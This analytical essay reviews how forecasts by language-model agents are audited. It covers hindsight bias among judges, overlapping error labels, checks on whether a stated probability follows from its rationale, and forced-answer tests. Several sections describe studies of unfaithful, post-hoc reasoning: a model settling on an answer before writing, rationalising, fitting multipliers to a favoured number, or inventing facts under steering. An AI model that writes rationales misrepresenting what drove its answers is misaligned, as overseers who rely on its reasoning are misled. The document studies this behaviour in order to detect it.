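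About 97% of the feedback concerned the diagnostic process rather than the result. Someone who read only the comments would have seen reasoned criticism of the trainee's thinking and little sign that the ending had influenced it. The criticism had some basis, since the trainee had failed to consider the alternative in both versions, but the ending changed how serious the lapse appeared. Van Sassen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which physicians found twice as many errors in a diagnostic process when the diagnosis proved wrong as when the same process led to the right one.

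Laypeople also judge the same decision less favorably when it turns out badly. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, participants rated a physician's decision to go ahead with a risky heart operation from −3 to 3. The average rating was 1.66 among those who read that the operation had succeeded and 0.88 among those who read that the patient had died. A later round gave similar results.

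Evidence of hindsight bias in language models acting as judges is mixed. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models for the probability of an outcome in an everyday situation. In separate runs, the prompt first disclosed that the outcome had occurred, told the model to set this aside, and asked what it would have predicted. Hindsight bias should have raised the estimates, but they fell slightly, on average, in all four model configurations tested for the effect, and Jhang could not identify why. Removing the instruction to ignore the outcome raised estimates by 3.9 percentage points in Claude Sonnet 5.5 and by 0.9 points in one configuration of Gemini 3.8 Flash. These shifts are small, but a judge searching a failed forecast for its flaw has more room to be influenced by the outcome than a model stating a probability.

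Telling a model to forget something is a weak safeguard. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 470 resolved forecasting questions and told them to use only what was known before a given date. If the instruction had worked, the models should have done equally well on events from before and after their training data ended, but it didn't work. Withholding the outcome from a judge is therefore safer than asking the judge to disregard it.

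Even a reader who doesn't know the outcome has an advantage over the model, because the reader sees all the evidence at once. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) compared the evidence that ten models gathered step by step on medical cases with the evidence the same models picked out when shown the complete case without the diagnosis. The models identified evidence for the correct diagnosis substantially more often when they saw the complete case. An analyst with an agent's full search log has a similar advantage, because a clue on the ninth of seventeen pages is easier to notice for someone who isn't still deciding what to search for next.

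A mistaken diagnosis can also affect later decisions. In *Lessons from Luck* (2026), the researchers scripted a run of a task with one of two tools and fixed whether it succeeded. A model then wrote a lesson from the result, and a fresh session of the same model chose a tool for the next run. When the better tool had failed by chance, the lesson and the report of the failure together made the new session more likely to choose the worse tool. When the new session read the same lesson with a report that the better tool had succeeded, it chose the worse tool in only 0.2% of runs.

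### What BTF-2's precautions leave open

To guard against hindsight bias among the expert readers, the BTF-2 audit included a comparison with the better system, which had not known the outcomes either, and a second run of the agent.

The better system gives the experts a standard that doesn't depend on hindsight. If it could forecast 30% for the Nigerian strike in October, a lower forecast than the agent's 72% was achievable at the time. But the outcome still determines which disagreements the experts read. Suppose the evidence supported 51%, so that the two forecasts were equally far off. Because there was no strike, the agent scored 0.518 and the system 0.09, and the question entered the sample as one of the agent's failures. If there had been a strike, the agent would have scored 0.078 and the system 0.49, and the experts would never have seen the question. In case after case, a reader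 of the resulting sample will find that the system's forecast seems to have been the better one.

The system is more accurate on average, so it was probably closer to the right probability more often than not. Its lead is small, though, and is weak evidence about any single question. Liptay and colleagues also acknowledge that the system may be overfitted to the BTF-2 questions, meaning that its design may suit these questions better than new ones. In that case the outcomes could have influenced the standard indirectly, although the system did not have access to a question's result when forecasting it.

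The rest of the sample is the forecasts with the worst scores, and the better system may have done just as badly on those. The paper doesn't report how many of the 24 serious errors come from each group.

Rerunning the agent removes accidents, such as a search that happened to return a misleading page, but not a reader's mistakes. If the agent was right to answer 20%, it will probably answer about 20% again for much the same reasons, and a reader who took those reasons for an error the first time will do so again.

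The EU sanctions forecast shows how hard it is to tell an error from bad luck. The agent gave 95% in both runs, and FutureSearch itself notes that a 95% forecast should fail one time in twenty. The repetition makes a slip unlikely, but a well-founded 95% would have repeated too. The better evidence of an error is that the agent noted a reason for the pattern to stop and dismissed it.

A stronger precaution would be to mix misses with good forecasts, hide the outcomes and ask readers to mark the flaws. Analysts could also copy the medical experiment by showing two groups of readers the same rationale with opposite outcomes. With a model as the reader, this would take one extra call per rationale. In the audits of event forecasts described so far, readers knew that the forecasts they were explaining had been wrong.

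### One forecast under two labels

Even an unbiased reader has to choose a label for the flaw, and the labels overlap, as they did for the missed forecasts of contact between the US and Venezuela and of turnout in New York. Schwarz attributes the turnout miss to caution, because the agent discounted its own calculation, while FutureSearch's post on historical patterns attributes it to reliance on past turnout.

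Even an accurate rationale wouldn't settle which label is right, because each label describes something the agent wrote. Gullibility is about how the agent read a source, reliance on the past is about where its estimate started, and caution is about the last step from the argument to the number. A single forecast can go wrong at all three points.

When some errors fit two diagnoses, the rule for choosing between them can determine which weakness looks more common, and readers of the study may never see that rule. Suppose that out of 24 errors, 8 fit only "gullible", 6 fit only "too cautious" and 10 fit both. If analysts give each error one label and choose "gullible" when both fit, they count 18 gullible errors and 6 too cautious ones. If they choose "too cautious" instead, they count 8 gullible errors and 16 too cautious ones.

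Allowing several labels per miss avoids this, and analysts can then check each label by having two people apply it independently. The share of cases on which they agree can be misleading when a label is rare. If two readers each find gullibility in 10% of the misses, they would agree on 82% of cases by chance, mostly by both answering no. If they actually agree on 90%, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, which is only moderate agreement.

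Rechtorík and colleagues report kappa for their study of number series, but the three audits of event forecasts do not. Two of the colleagues labelled 36 answers independently and reached a kappa of 0.565. The team chose their model judge because it agreed with the manual labels 90.3% of the time, but that figure, unlike kappa, isn't corrected for chance, so it doesn't show that the judge was more reliable than the people. Some flaws on the questionnaire were very rare. For example, the judge found invented numbers in almost no answers, and a judge that always answered no on that item would have matched the human labels nearly every time.

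Van Sassen and colleagues also report kappa for two doctors who classified the supervisors' comments. After agreeing on rules and practising together on some of the comments, the doctors reached 0.74 on whether a comment used polite language, 0.62 on whether it concerned the process and 0.52 on whether it concerned the outcome. Whether an agent took a politician too literally is surely harder to judge than whether a comment is polite.

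Agreement between readers also can't reveal a bias they share. Two supervisors who know that the patient came to harm may agree closely on a harsh verdict. In the invented example of 70 misses, two readers could flag the same 40 rationales as flawed and reach a kappa of 1, even though the flaw is just as common among the good forecasts.

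## Does the probability follow from the written argument?

Most rationales contain no figures that a reader could use to calculate the probability, so readers have to judge whether the argument supports it. The forecast of turnout in New York's 2025 mayoral election is an exception because the agent wrote out a calculation before it answered.

The question was whether voters would cast more than 1.3 million ballots in the November general election. Schwarz reports that the Claude Opus 4.6 agent started from the 1.1 million ballots cast in the June primary and multiplied by 1.22, the ratio of general to primary turnout in past elections, to get 1.34 million, which is above the threshold. The agent called this figure "unstable across cycles" and gave a 25% chance that turnout would exceed 1.3 million.

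### Can an unstable ratio justify 25%?

Turnout would pass 1.3 million if the ratio exceeded 1.3 / 1.1, or about 1.18. The agent estimated the ratio at 1.22. If the true ratio was equally likely to fall above or below that estimate, the chance of passing the threshold was more than 50%. Greater uncertainty about the ratio would then bring the chance closer to 50% but never below it. If the possible ratios follow a bell curve centred on 1.22, the chance is 65% with a standard deviation of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 54% with 0.4.

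A 25% probability with a standard deviation of 0.2 requires moving the centre of the curve down to about 1.05, which means an expected turnout of about 1.15 million. Instability alone doesn't justify that shift. If most past ratios were near 1.05 and a single high one had pulled the average up to 1.22, 25% would be sensible, but Schwarz doesn't list the past ratios.

FutureSearch's post on historical patterns contains a likelier source for the low number. No mayoral general election had reached 1.3 million ballots since 2001, and recent ones had drawn about as many voters as the 2025 primary. Someone who ignored the ratio and expected ordinary turnout would be close to the 1.15 million that a 25% forecast implies. Combining the record with the calculation could also give about 25%. If the record alone implied a 10% chance, a two-thirds weight on the record and one-third on the calculation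 would yield 26%.

The 25% probability doesn't follow from the calculation, but it might follow from the whole rationale if the agent also cited the long run of low turnouts and meant to give that history more weight. Schwarz's charge that the agent "chickened out" is fair only if nothing else in the text supports the lower number.

The outcome doesn't settle whether the probability follows from the written argument. According to the NYC Board of Elections' *Statement and Return Report for Certification* (2025), voters cast 2,218,647 ballots, including 24,443 with no recorded vote for mayor. Ballotpedia's *Mayoral election in New York, New York, 2025 (June 24 Democratic primary)* gives 1,071,730 votes in the primary, so the actual ratio was about 2.07. The agent was right that the ratio was unstable. Its calculation was on the correct side of the threshold but almost 900,000 ballots too low.

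Part of the surprise came from people who couldn't vote in the primary, which was open only to registered Democrats. The New York City Campaign Finance Board's *Aligning Registration Deadlines Could Boost NYC Voter Participation, Report Posits* puts general-election turnout among voters registered with no party at 29.6%, up 18.2 points from 2021, an increase that a ratio from past elections could not have captured.

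The exact primary count also weakens the case against the agent a little. Multiplied by 1.22, it gives 1.308 million, only about 7,500 above the threshold. That puts the chance barely above 50%, but 25% is still much lower.

None of Schwarz's other examples of underconfidence is this clear. For the UN resolution on Gaza, the agent named a route by which it might pass, cited a precedent, and gave 8%. But naming a route doesn't imply a particular probability, so there is no number to compare with the 8%. The 85% forecast for the Argentine peso fits its rationale well. By Schwarz's own account, the agent spent seven sourced paragraphs on the case for a fall and one bullet point on the election that prevented it. If the forecast was an error, the fault was in the argument rather than in the step from argument to number.

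### What the number stands for

An analyst has to know what a model's number measures before comparing it with the written argument. The answer "no, 0.85" may mean an 85% chance that the event won't happen or an 85% chance that it will.

Karkar and Chopra scored each model's confidence as the probability of yes, but in their examples it is sometimes the probability of the answer the model gave. In the S&P 500 forecast, "no" with 0.34 means a 34% chance of yes, while in the tariff forecast, "no" with 0.85 means the model was 85% sure of no.

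Simple arithmetic can expose this kind of confusion without access to any single forecast. If each probability is on the same side of 50% as its answer, a correct answer has a squared error of at most 0.25 and a wrong one at most 1. With *a* for the share of correct answers:

highest possible Brier score = 0.25a + (1 − a) = 1 − 0.75a

GPT-4.1 scored 0.40, above its limit of 0.34. It exceeded its limit again when the researchers supplied news. With 76% correct, it could have scored 0.43 at worst, but its published score is 0.46.

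Misreading the model's confidence in its answer as the probability of yes would easily produce such scores. If GPT-4.1 had put 0.85 next to every answer, each event that happened would score 0.0225 and each that didn't would score 0.7225, whatever the model had answered. The average would be about 0.40 if 13 or 14 of the 25 events didn't happen.

An analyst who overlooked this would read an argument against an event, see 0.85 beside it, and wrongly record an inconsistency.

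### Hiding the number from readers

A reader who can see the probability will tend to find a way for the argument to lead to it. Someone who knows that the turnout forecast was 25% may take "unstable" as a decisive objection, and someone who has been told 55% may take the same word as a mild caveat. So a better test of consistency hides the number:

1. Take a mixture of good and bad forecasts and delete the probability from each rationale, along with any phrase that restates it.
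2. Give each question and rationale to several readers, people or models, who don't know the outcome. Ask them what probability the argument supports.
3. Ask other readers for a probability from the question alone.
4. Compare the readers' estimates with one another and with the hidden number.

Suppose five people read a rationale without seeing the model's forecast of 25%, and estimate 50%, 55%, 60%, 60% and 70%. Their estimates roughly agree and none is near 25%, so the forecast doesn't match the rationale. If they had estimated 15%, 30%, 55%, 70% and 85%, the rationale wouldn't support any particular number, and we couldn't justify calling the forecast consistent or inconsistent with it.

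A forecast in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows why deleting restatements of the number matters. An OpenAI research agent, o3-deep-research, was asked whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. They had closed at $297.84 the day before, so they needed to rise 0.7%. The agent assumed that daily moves have a standard deviation of about 1% and put the chance of a large enough rise at "30–40%". It then suggested that the baseline might be nearer 50%, called the question essentially a coin toss, said it would lean slightly below an even chance, and answered 45%.

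The agent's assumption implies about 23%, as a reader who worked through the calculation would find. Someone who skipped to the closing sentences would guess 45% and report a perfect match with the agent's forecast.

The readers who see only the question serve as a control, because a well-informed reader might guess the hidden number without the rationale. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) uses this kind of control on everyday questions, comparing ratings of an answer's plausibility, from "impossible" to "very likely", with and without a rationale. In a test of forecasts, only the difference in estimates between readers with and without the rationale can be attributed to it.

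Readers may also disagree about what words mean. If a model writes that an event is "unlikely" and means 10%, a reader who takes the word to mean 25% will see a mismatch. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tests models on this by asking them for the number that a word suggests, with and without an explanation, and for a word that matches a random number. Anyone running the hidden-number test could put the same questions to each reader first. Using the forecasting model itself as a reader would reduce misunderstandings, but that reader would share the model's unstated assumptions.

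Nobody seems to have run this full test on forecasts of real events. The closest attempt is *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of forecasts on prediction markets, where people trade on the outcomes of events. A model judge scored each forecast on five qualities, including how well the prediction fits the reasoning, and human raters used the same rubric on 170 predictions. But a judge has to see the prediction to score that fit, and seeing it could bias the score in a way that hiding the number would prevent.

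Results from *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) suggest that the hidden-number test is feasible. Models answered questions about images and wrote rationales. Five people then received 50 questions each, with the rationale but without the image or the answer, and tried to infer the model's answer. They succeeded 86.2% of the time, and a model doing the same task succeeded 94.3% of the time. But most of the questions were multiple-choice or yes-or-no, so the reader only had to identify the option the rationale favoured, which is easier than telling an argument for 60% from an argument for 75%.

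*Martingale Score* (2025) comes closer to probabilities. People and models read a model's reasoning and rated the belief it expressed. Two human readers' ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72, on about 20 problems each. That is encouraging, but a reader whose estimates were always 15 points too high would still have a perfect correlation, so the test also needs to measure how far apart the ratings are.

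### What mismatches and matches can show

If careful readers of the turnout rationale estimated about 55% and the forecast was 25%, then the argument as they understood it did not determine the number. Something the agent left out must have lowered it, perhaps a habit of leaning toward no, a figure from a page it had read, or an argument in the trace that it dropped from the rationale. A mismatch shows that the explanation is incomplete, but not what is missing. The written argument may still have affected the forecast, since the agent might have answered 10% without the calculation.

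Sometimes the influence missing from a rationale comes from software outside the model. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system in which a model searches the web and, after each step, rewrites its probability and a summary of the evidence. The software limits each submitted probability to between 5% and 95%, averages five runs, and adjusts the result based on how well calibrated earlier forecasts were. The text from the five runs could not describe those adjustments.

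One question for this system was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. It didn't. One run found that the site uses static map images, predicted that they would take years to update, and gave a probability of 28%. The five runs averaged 57%. An analyst who compared that run's argument with the average would find a large mismatch, caused entirely by the averaging. So analysts should compare a rationale with the probability from its own run, before any adjustment.

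A match between argument and probability is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because a model can easily write an argument to fit a probability it has already chosen. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) looks for such early answers in models' internal activations. An argument can also fit the probability and still be bad. On the Apple question, another OpenAI agent, o4-mini-deep-research, cited record highs, strong earnings and optimistic analysts, and gave a 75% chance. That probability fits the argument, but the argument leaves out how far the shares usually move in a day, and the forecast was the worst of the four that Cao and colleagues print for that question.

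The image study shows that readers can recover wrong answers too. The models answered 75.9% of the questions correctly, so 24.1% of the answers were wrong. The judge failed to recover the model's answer only 5.7% of the time. Even if all those failures were on wrong answers, the judge recovered at least three-quarters of the wrong ones.

Two forecasts can also contradict each other even when each rationale fits its own number. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives a toy example in which a model assigns 40% and 50% to two related election questions. Because of how the events are connected, at least one forecast must be wrong. One rationale might discuss how parties choose nominees, and the other the economy and the polls. Comparing each rationale with its own number would not reveal the contradiction.

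### Computing the probability from stated parts

A forecaster can calculate the probability from figures in the written argument instead of checking afterwards whether the two fit. Cao and colleagues built AuditForecast, a system that does this.

The agent begins with a *base probability*, which reflects the ordinary course of events. Where possible, it calculates this from a formula, using inputs it looks up. It then lists *factors*, which are current developments that the formula leaves out, and gives each an *odds multiplier*. The multiplier is above 1 if the factor makes the event more likely and below 1 if less likely.

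Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 30% corresponds to odds of 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43. With *p₀* for the base probability and *m₁* to *mₙ* for the multipliers:

final odds = p₀ / (1 − p₀) × m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

final probability = final odds / (1 + final odds)

For example, suppose the base probability is 30%, or odds of 0.43, and two factors have multipliers of 1.5 and 0.8. The final odds are 0.43 × 1.5 × 0.8, or 0.51, which is a probability of 34%.

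The method comes from Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. The odds of an event should be multiplied by the probability of seeing the evidence if the event is going to happen, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event isn't. Evidence that is twice as likely before a "yes" as before a "no" therefore doubles the odds of a "yes".

Multiplying several of these odds multipliers together is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome. Suppose two news reports describe the same development, which deserves a multiplier of 1.5. Counting it once raises 30% to 39%, and counting it twice raises it to 49%. AuditForecast therefore tells the agent to merge factors with a common cause and to leave out anything the base probability already covers.

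On the Apple question, the agent assumed that the shares were as likely to rise as to fall and calculated the chance of a close above $300 from their overnight price and usual daily movement. This gave a base probability of 23.6%, to which the agent applied three multipliers: 0.85 for weak stock-index futures, 0.78 because the shares had repeatedly risen above $300 without staying there, and 1.12 for good earnings and a share buyback. The agent arrived at 19%, and the shares closed below $300.

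A reader can dispute each step. The agent calculated its base probability from an overnight price of $296.71, which was already below the previous close. Using the close would have given a base of about 32%. The overnight price probably reflected some of the weakness in the futures, so the agent may have counted the same bad news twice, despite its instructions. A reader who doubts that past failures to stay above $300 matter can remove the multiplier for them and get 23%.

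The same format would have made the turnout forecast easier to assess. The calculation, with a standard deviation of 0.2, gives a base probability of 58%. To bring that down to 25%, the agent would have had to multiply the odds by about 0.25 and explain why, and "unstable across cycles" would plainly not have been a sufficient explanation.

### How accurate it is

Cao and colleagues tested AuditForecast on questions that were still open when the agents answered and resolved within a week, in April and May 2026. They compared it with an ordinary agent that searches and then writes a forecast. The table gives Brier scores on 831 questions with GPT-5.4 as the underlying model. Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets, and FutureX is a forecasting benchmark.

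| Source of questions | Questions | Ordinary agent | AuditForecast | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 562 | 0.1342 | 0.1225 | 0.1494 |
| Kalshi | 220 | 0.1028 | 0.0870 | 0.1060 |
| FutureX | 49 | 0.1274 | 0.0922 | – |

AuditForecast also beat the ordinary agent when the underlying model was GPT-5.4-mini or Gemini 3 Flash. With those models, it beat the market price on Polymarket but not on Kalshi.

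The improvement depends on the kind of question. About two-thirds of the Polymarket questions ask whether a price or similar value will cross a threshold, and good formulas exist for these. On Polymarket's sports questions, AuditForecast scored 0.2517 with GPT-5.4 and the ordinary agent scored 0.2538. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. On FutureX, the published averages imply that more than half of the gain came from about five questions.

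A further experiment with GPT-5.4, on 37 Polymarket events, measured how much individual steps contributed. The full system scored 0.0764, where lower is better. The score was 0.0815 when the agent weighed the same kind of factors in prose and chose the final number itself, 0.0824 without the check for independent factors, and 0.0817 without the check against the base probability. Each change made the forecasts only slightly worse. If each event contributed one forecast, changing a single forecast from 19% to 45% for an event that didn't happen would account for almost the whole gap between the full system and the prose version.

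There is good evidence that a sensible formula helps on questions that suit one, but only weak evidence that combining the factors mechanically improves accuracy. The stronger argument for combining them mechanically is that readers can check that step.

### Where the stated parts are still vague

AuditForecast's arithmetic is only as clear as its inputs. When no formula applies, the agent is prompted to estimate the base probability from a qualitative assessment. For a question such as whether a Nigerian union will call a strike, the agent would judge the base probability much as an ordinary agent judges its forecast, then apply multipliers to it.

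Even when the agent uses a formula, it may leave out an important number. Cao and colleagues print a forecast of a baseball game between the Seattle Mariners and the St. Louis Cardinals. The agent used a formula that compares the teams' records, 11–15 and 14–10, and gave Seattle a base probability of 47%. With those records, the formula gives 34%. The agent wrote that it had moved the records toward .500 because the season was young, which is reasonable, but it didn't state how far. To get 47%, it must have moved them about four-fifths of the way. Without that adjustment, its two multipliers would have produced a final forecast of 43% instead of 56%, making St. Louis the favourite.

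Another of their examples is a forecast of whether the singer Olivia Dean would have more than 206 million streams in a week. The agent estimated 149 million on Spotify and wrote that worldwide streams are typically 1.45 to 1.55 times as many, or 216 to 231 million. The whole range is above the threshold, yet the base probability was 72%. A probability that low makes sense only if the ratio can vary much more than the stated range. The agent mentioned "moderate variance" but gave no figure for it. Seattle won, and Dean passed the threshold, so an audit of only the bad forecasts would have included neither report.

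Cao and colleagues also audited the individual parts, concentrating on forecasts of share prices. For the base probability, 91.8% of the forecasts used the same family of formulas. They differed mainly in how they measured volatility, the usual size of price movements. Some took it from past prices, some from option prices, and some from both. Each method beat the market price on the questions where it was used.

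To check the multipliers, a model acting as judge reconstructed what had happened between the forecast and the resolution, then assessed each factor. It rated 73% of the multipliers as pointing in the right direction and 66% as about the right size. Exaggerated factors were much more common than understated ones. The judge also found that the agent had included 74% of the important factors it could have known about. In forecasts for 22 April 2026, for example, the agent's search summary often mentioned news of a ceasefire involving Iran, but the agent made this a factor only about half the time.

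This judge had access to the outcome, so it might mark a justified multiplier of 1.05 for a small piece of good news as pointing the wrong way merely because the share price then fell. The audit also measures whether the multipliers agreed with later events, not whether they determined the forecast.

### Could the agent choose multipliers to fit its answer?

The agent may pick multipliers that lead to a number it already favours. Suppose its base probability is 30% but it favours 20%. To get there, it must multiply the odds by about 0.58, which it can do with three factors whose multipliers are 0.80, 0.85 and 0.86. Each looks like a modest, sensible adjustment. The report would be consistent and anyone could verify the arithmetic, but the multipliers would be a post-hoc justification.

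The agent fills in a form in a fixed order, with the base probability before the factors and the final probability last. This offers some protection against an argument written to justify a probability already chosen. But a reasoning model can work through the whole forecast before it writes the first field, so the order of the form doesn't prove that the model made its decisions in that order.

Repeated runs on the same question might reveal whether the agent is choosing its base and multipliers to reach a particular number. If it chooses each part on its merits, runs that start with a higher base should usually end with a higher forecast. If it is aiming for a particular number, high bases will tend to come with low multipliers, and the final probabilities will vary less than the bases do. This pattern can also have a legitimate cause, because a run that includes a piece of news in its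 base is right to leave it out of the multipliers.

A stricter design would use separate model calls for the base probability and each multiplier, hide each call's answer from the others, and multiply the answers with ordinary software. A call's own prediction of the outcome could still bias its multiplier, but the call would lack the numbers needed to calculate which multiplier produces a particular forecast.

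## Is the forecast settled before the reasoning is written?

AuditForecast's fixed form doesn't show whether the agent's forecast was settled before it filled in the first field. Any written argument may likewise be a post-hoc justification. Researchers test for this with a *forced answer*, in which the model must answer without writing any reasoning, and compare the result with its usual forecast.

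### How the forced-answer test works

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports the main test on forecasting questions. It is by researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, and Eternis, which trains models to forecast. They tested an Eternis forecaster with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), whereas some models have a trillion or more.

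1. The researchers gave the model a question with some background and, for most questions, five news articles. The model reasoned, then gave a short answer and its confidence that the answer was right. They ran this ten times per question and noted the most common answer.
2. They gave the model the same prompt but wrote the start of its response themselves: an empty reasoning section, followed by the opening of the answer field. The model's next words had to be its answer. They ran this ten times too.
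3. They compared the answers, the stated confidence and the accuracy.

Forecasts made with and without written reasoning should often differ, with the reasoned ones more accurate, if the reasoning decides the forecast, but they should be much the same if the forecast is already settled.

The questions were open-ended. One asked where the first court hearing of a rapper charged with a terror offence would take place. The model's confidence is therefore its estimate of the chance that its own answer is right, not that an event will happen, so the test doesn't directly cover the yes-or-no forecasts discussed so far.

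### Results for the Eternis forecaster

| Question set | Questions | News articles in the prompt | Correlation of confidence with and without reasoning | Same answer with and without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenForesight test set | 302 | Usually five | 0.90 | 67% |
| Al Jazeera, late 2025 | 491 | Usually five | 0.87 | 64% |
| Al Jazeera, early 2026 | 330 | None | 0.78 | 56% |

The correlation measures how similarly the two methods rank the questions by the model's confidence. A value of 1 would mean an identical order, and 0 would mean no relation. The model was also about as confident before reasoning as after it. But even when the correlation across hundreds of questions is high, confidence can shift a lot on a few of them, and an analyst studying the model's errors is interested in only a few questions.

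The answers changed more often than the confidence did. In the first set, the forced answer differed from the usual reasoned one on a third of the questions. Some of these differences may be *run-to-run variation*, the spread of a model's forecasts across repeated runs of the same prompt. The researchers measured this variation only for Eternis's smaller, 8-billion-parameter model. That model gave its most common answer in 66% of runs at the lowest randomness setting they tried and in 30% at the highest, so two batches of reasoned answers would sometimes disagree too.

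Reasoning made the forecasts only slightly more accurate. The gain was 1.9 percentage points on the first set, or about six of 302 questions, and smaller on the Al Jazeera sets. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning led to the right answer in 4% of cases and to the same wrong answer in 72%. In the remaining 24%, it presumably led to a different wrong answer.

These last figures suggest that reasoning changed fewer answers than the table implies. About two-thirds of the forced answers were wrong, and correcting 4% of those would add 2.7 points to accuracy. The net gain was 1.9 points, which means that reasoning spoiled very few right answers. If it kept nearly all the right answers and 72% of the wrong ones, it kept about 80% overall, not the table's 67%. The gap probably arises because the researchers compared sampled answers for the table, but for the wrong answers they compared the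 probabilities that the model assigned to each candidate. Together, the two measures suggest that reasoning changed the answer on between a fifth and a third of the questions.

The candidate probabilities also show what reasoning did on the other questions. On about two-thirds of the 302, it raised the probability of the leading candidate. How much it helped depended on how widely the model had spread its probability beforehand:

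- where one answer had nearly all the probability, accuracy rose from 54% to 56%;
- in the middle third of questions, it rose from 35% to 39%;
- where the probability was spread most widely, it rose from 9% to 13%.

In the last group, only 5% of the prompts mentioned the right answer, and reasoning can't extract a fact that the articles don't contain. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to decide, from the forced answer's candidates, when the model could skip its reasoning. This reduced the text the model generated by 30–47%, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

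### Removing the reasoning and altering it

The forced answer is the extreme case of an older test. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence on eight sets of multiple-choice questions and asked for an answer at each point. The full reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

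The researchers also planted mistakes in the model's reasoning and let it continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When they changed the 24% to 20%, the model worked out 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. Planted mistakes changed the most answers on largely the same tasks as cutting the reasoning did.

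Removing a model's reasoning tests whether the model needed it, while planting a mistake tests whether the answer follows the text. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found that small models can answer without their reasoning but still be swayed by it. In one task, the models had to spot anachronisms in statements about history. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with dots, each of the five models changed at most 20% of its answers. When they substituted misleading reasoning, every model changed more than half.

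The Eternis result comes from removing the reasoning, so it shows that the forecaster mostly didn't need its reasoning to reach its answer. A bad argument in the reasoning might still have changed the answer, so an analyst who blames a miss on a bad argument can't check that explanation by forcing an answer without reasoning.

### Text written after the answer has stabilised

How early a model settles on an answer depends on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, at many points and forced an answer each time. They also had a third model judge whether the unfinished reasoning had reached an answer yet.

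On an exam that mostly tests recall, forced answers matched the final answer from early in the reasoning, well before the text revealed it. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall a historical term and went through all four options three times. A *probe*, a small classifier trained to read information from a model's internal activations, had assigned the final answer more than 90% probability from the start. On graduate-level science questions, forced answers began near chance and improved gradually, and the text revealed the answer at a similar pace, with the closest match for DeepSeek-R1.

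The Eternis forecaster settles early, as in the recall case, but the reason may differ. On a recall question, further reasoning adds nothing because the model has already recalled the answer. The forecaster was wrong about two-thirds of the time, so in many cases it had run out of relevant evidence instead. Raphaël Sarfati and Siddharth Boppana worked on both studies, so the studies aren't fully independent.

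Boppana and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered or backtracked in its written reasoning about twice as often per step when the probe had not been confident throughout. Such passages are therefore some evidence of real uncertainty. But the researchers found no consistent link between when the written change occurred and when the internal one did.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied nine downloadable models on seven reasoning benchmarks. At each reasoning step, they estimated whether the model had internally committed to the correct answer and checked whether the text had reached that answer. The two agreed at 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches they detected, 58.0% were steps at which the internal estimate had stopped changing while the text continued, though one mismatch can count under several categories. Replacing the text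 at these steps left accuracy essentially unchanged, which suggests that the models weren't using it.

This study tracks the probability of the correct answer, so it can't detect when a model settles early on a wrong one.

### How an early answer can shape the reasoning

A model's initial preference for an answer may also affect the reasoning it writes. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured the prior beliefs of three small models by the probabilities they gave each option before any reasoning. Models with strong prior beliefs tended to keep their answers, right or wrong. In the paper's main example, they also wrote shorter reasoning, with more support for their choice and less argument against the alternatives.

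The researchers then gave a model another model's reasoning for a different answer. On commonsense questions, models with weak prior beliefs adopted that answer about 80% of the time, and models with strong prior beliefs did so about 50% of the time.

A model may neglect counterarguments in its rationale because it was already confident in its forecast. An analyst who notices the neglect will probably conclude that it made the forecast too confident, but the rationale would look the same in both cases.

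False statements can arise in this way too. Cox and colleagues found that a pattern in their models' activations before the reasoning began predicted the final answer well on every task except logical deduction. They then altered the activations to push the model toward the opposite answer while it wrote. The answer often flipped, and the model sometimes invented a fact to support the new answer. Asked whether a sentence about sport was plausible, a model that had previously answered correctly now wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

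The push toward the wrong answer produced that false statement, but an analyst would naturally blame the statement for the wrong answer. The experiment is artificial, though. The researchers kept pushing while the model wrote its final answer, so part of the effect may have bypassed the reasoning. When they tried the method on a model trained to reason at length, they had little success changing its answers.

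In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, models trained to reason at length were the worst at disregarding later events when forecasting, even though their reasoning traces kept most closely to the information they were allowed to use. The researchers suspect that such training teaches models to rationalise their predictions. The result is good evidence that the traces left out something that influenced the forecasts, but it doesn't show when the forecasts were settled.

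### Why an early answer can still have an accurate rationale

A model processes the whole prompt before writing anything, so the evidence in the prompt can influence an answer the model is forced to give immediately as easily as one it reasons through first. A rationale written after the forecast is settled may still be correct about what produced it, as with the governor's hint about interest rates.

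The Eternis forecasters seem to rely on their articles. When the articles mentioned the correct answer, the smaller model was right 86–94% of the time, compared with 26–33% when they didn't. The same researchers separately investigated whether the reasoning names the particular articles that moved the forecast, by removing and inserting articles.

Wan and colleagues also found that models usually gave the same answer with and without reasoning when their prior beliefs were strong, but their answers departed from their written reasoning more often when those beliefs were weak. Early settlement and unfaithfulness therefore tend to occur on different questions, so a forced-answer match is a poor test of faithfulness.

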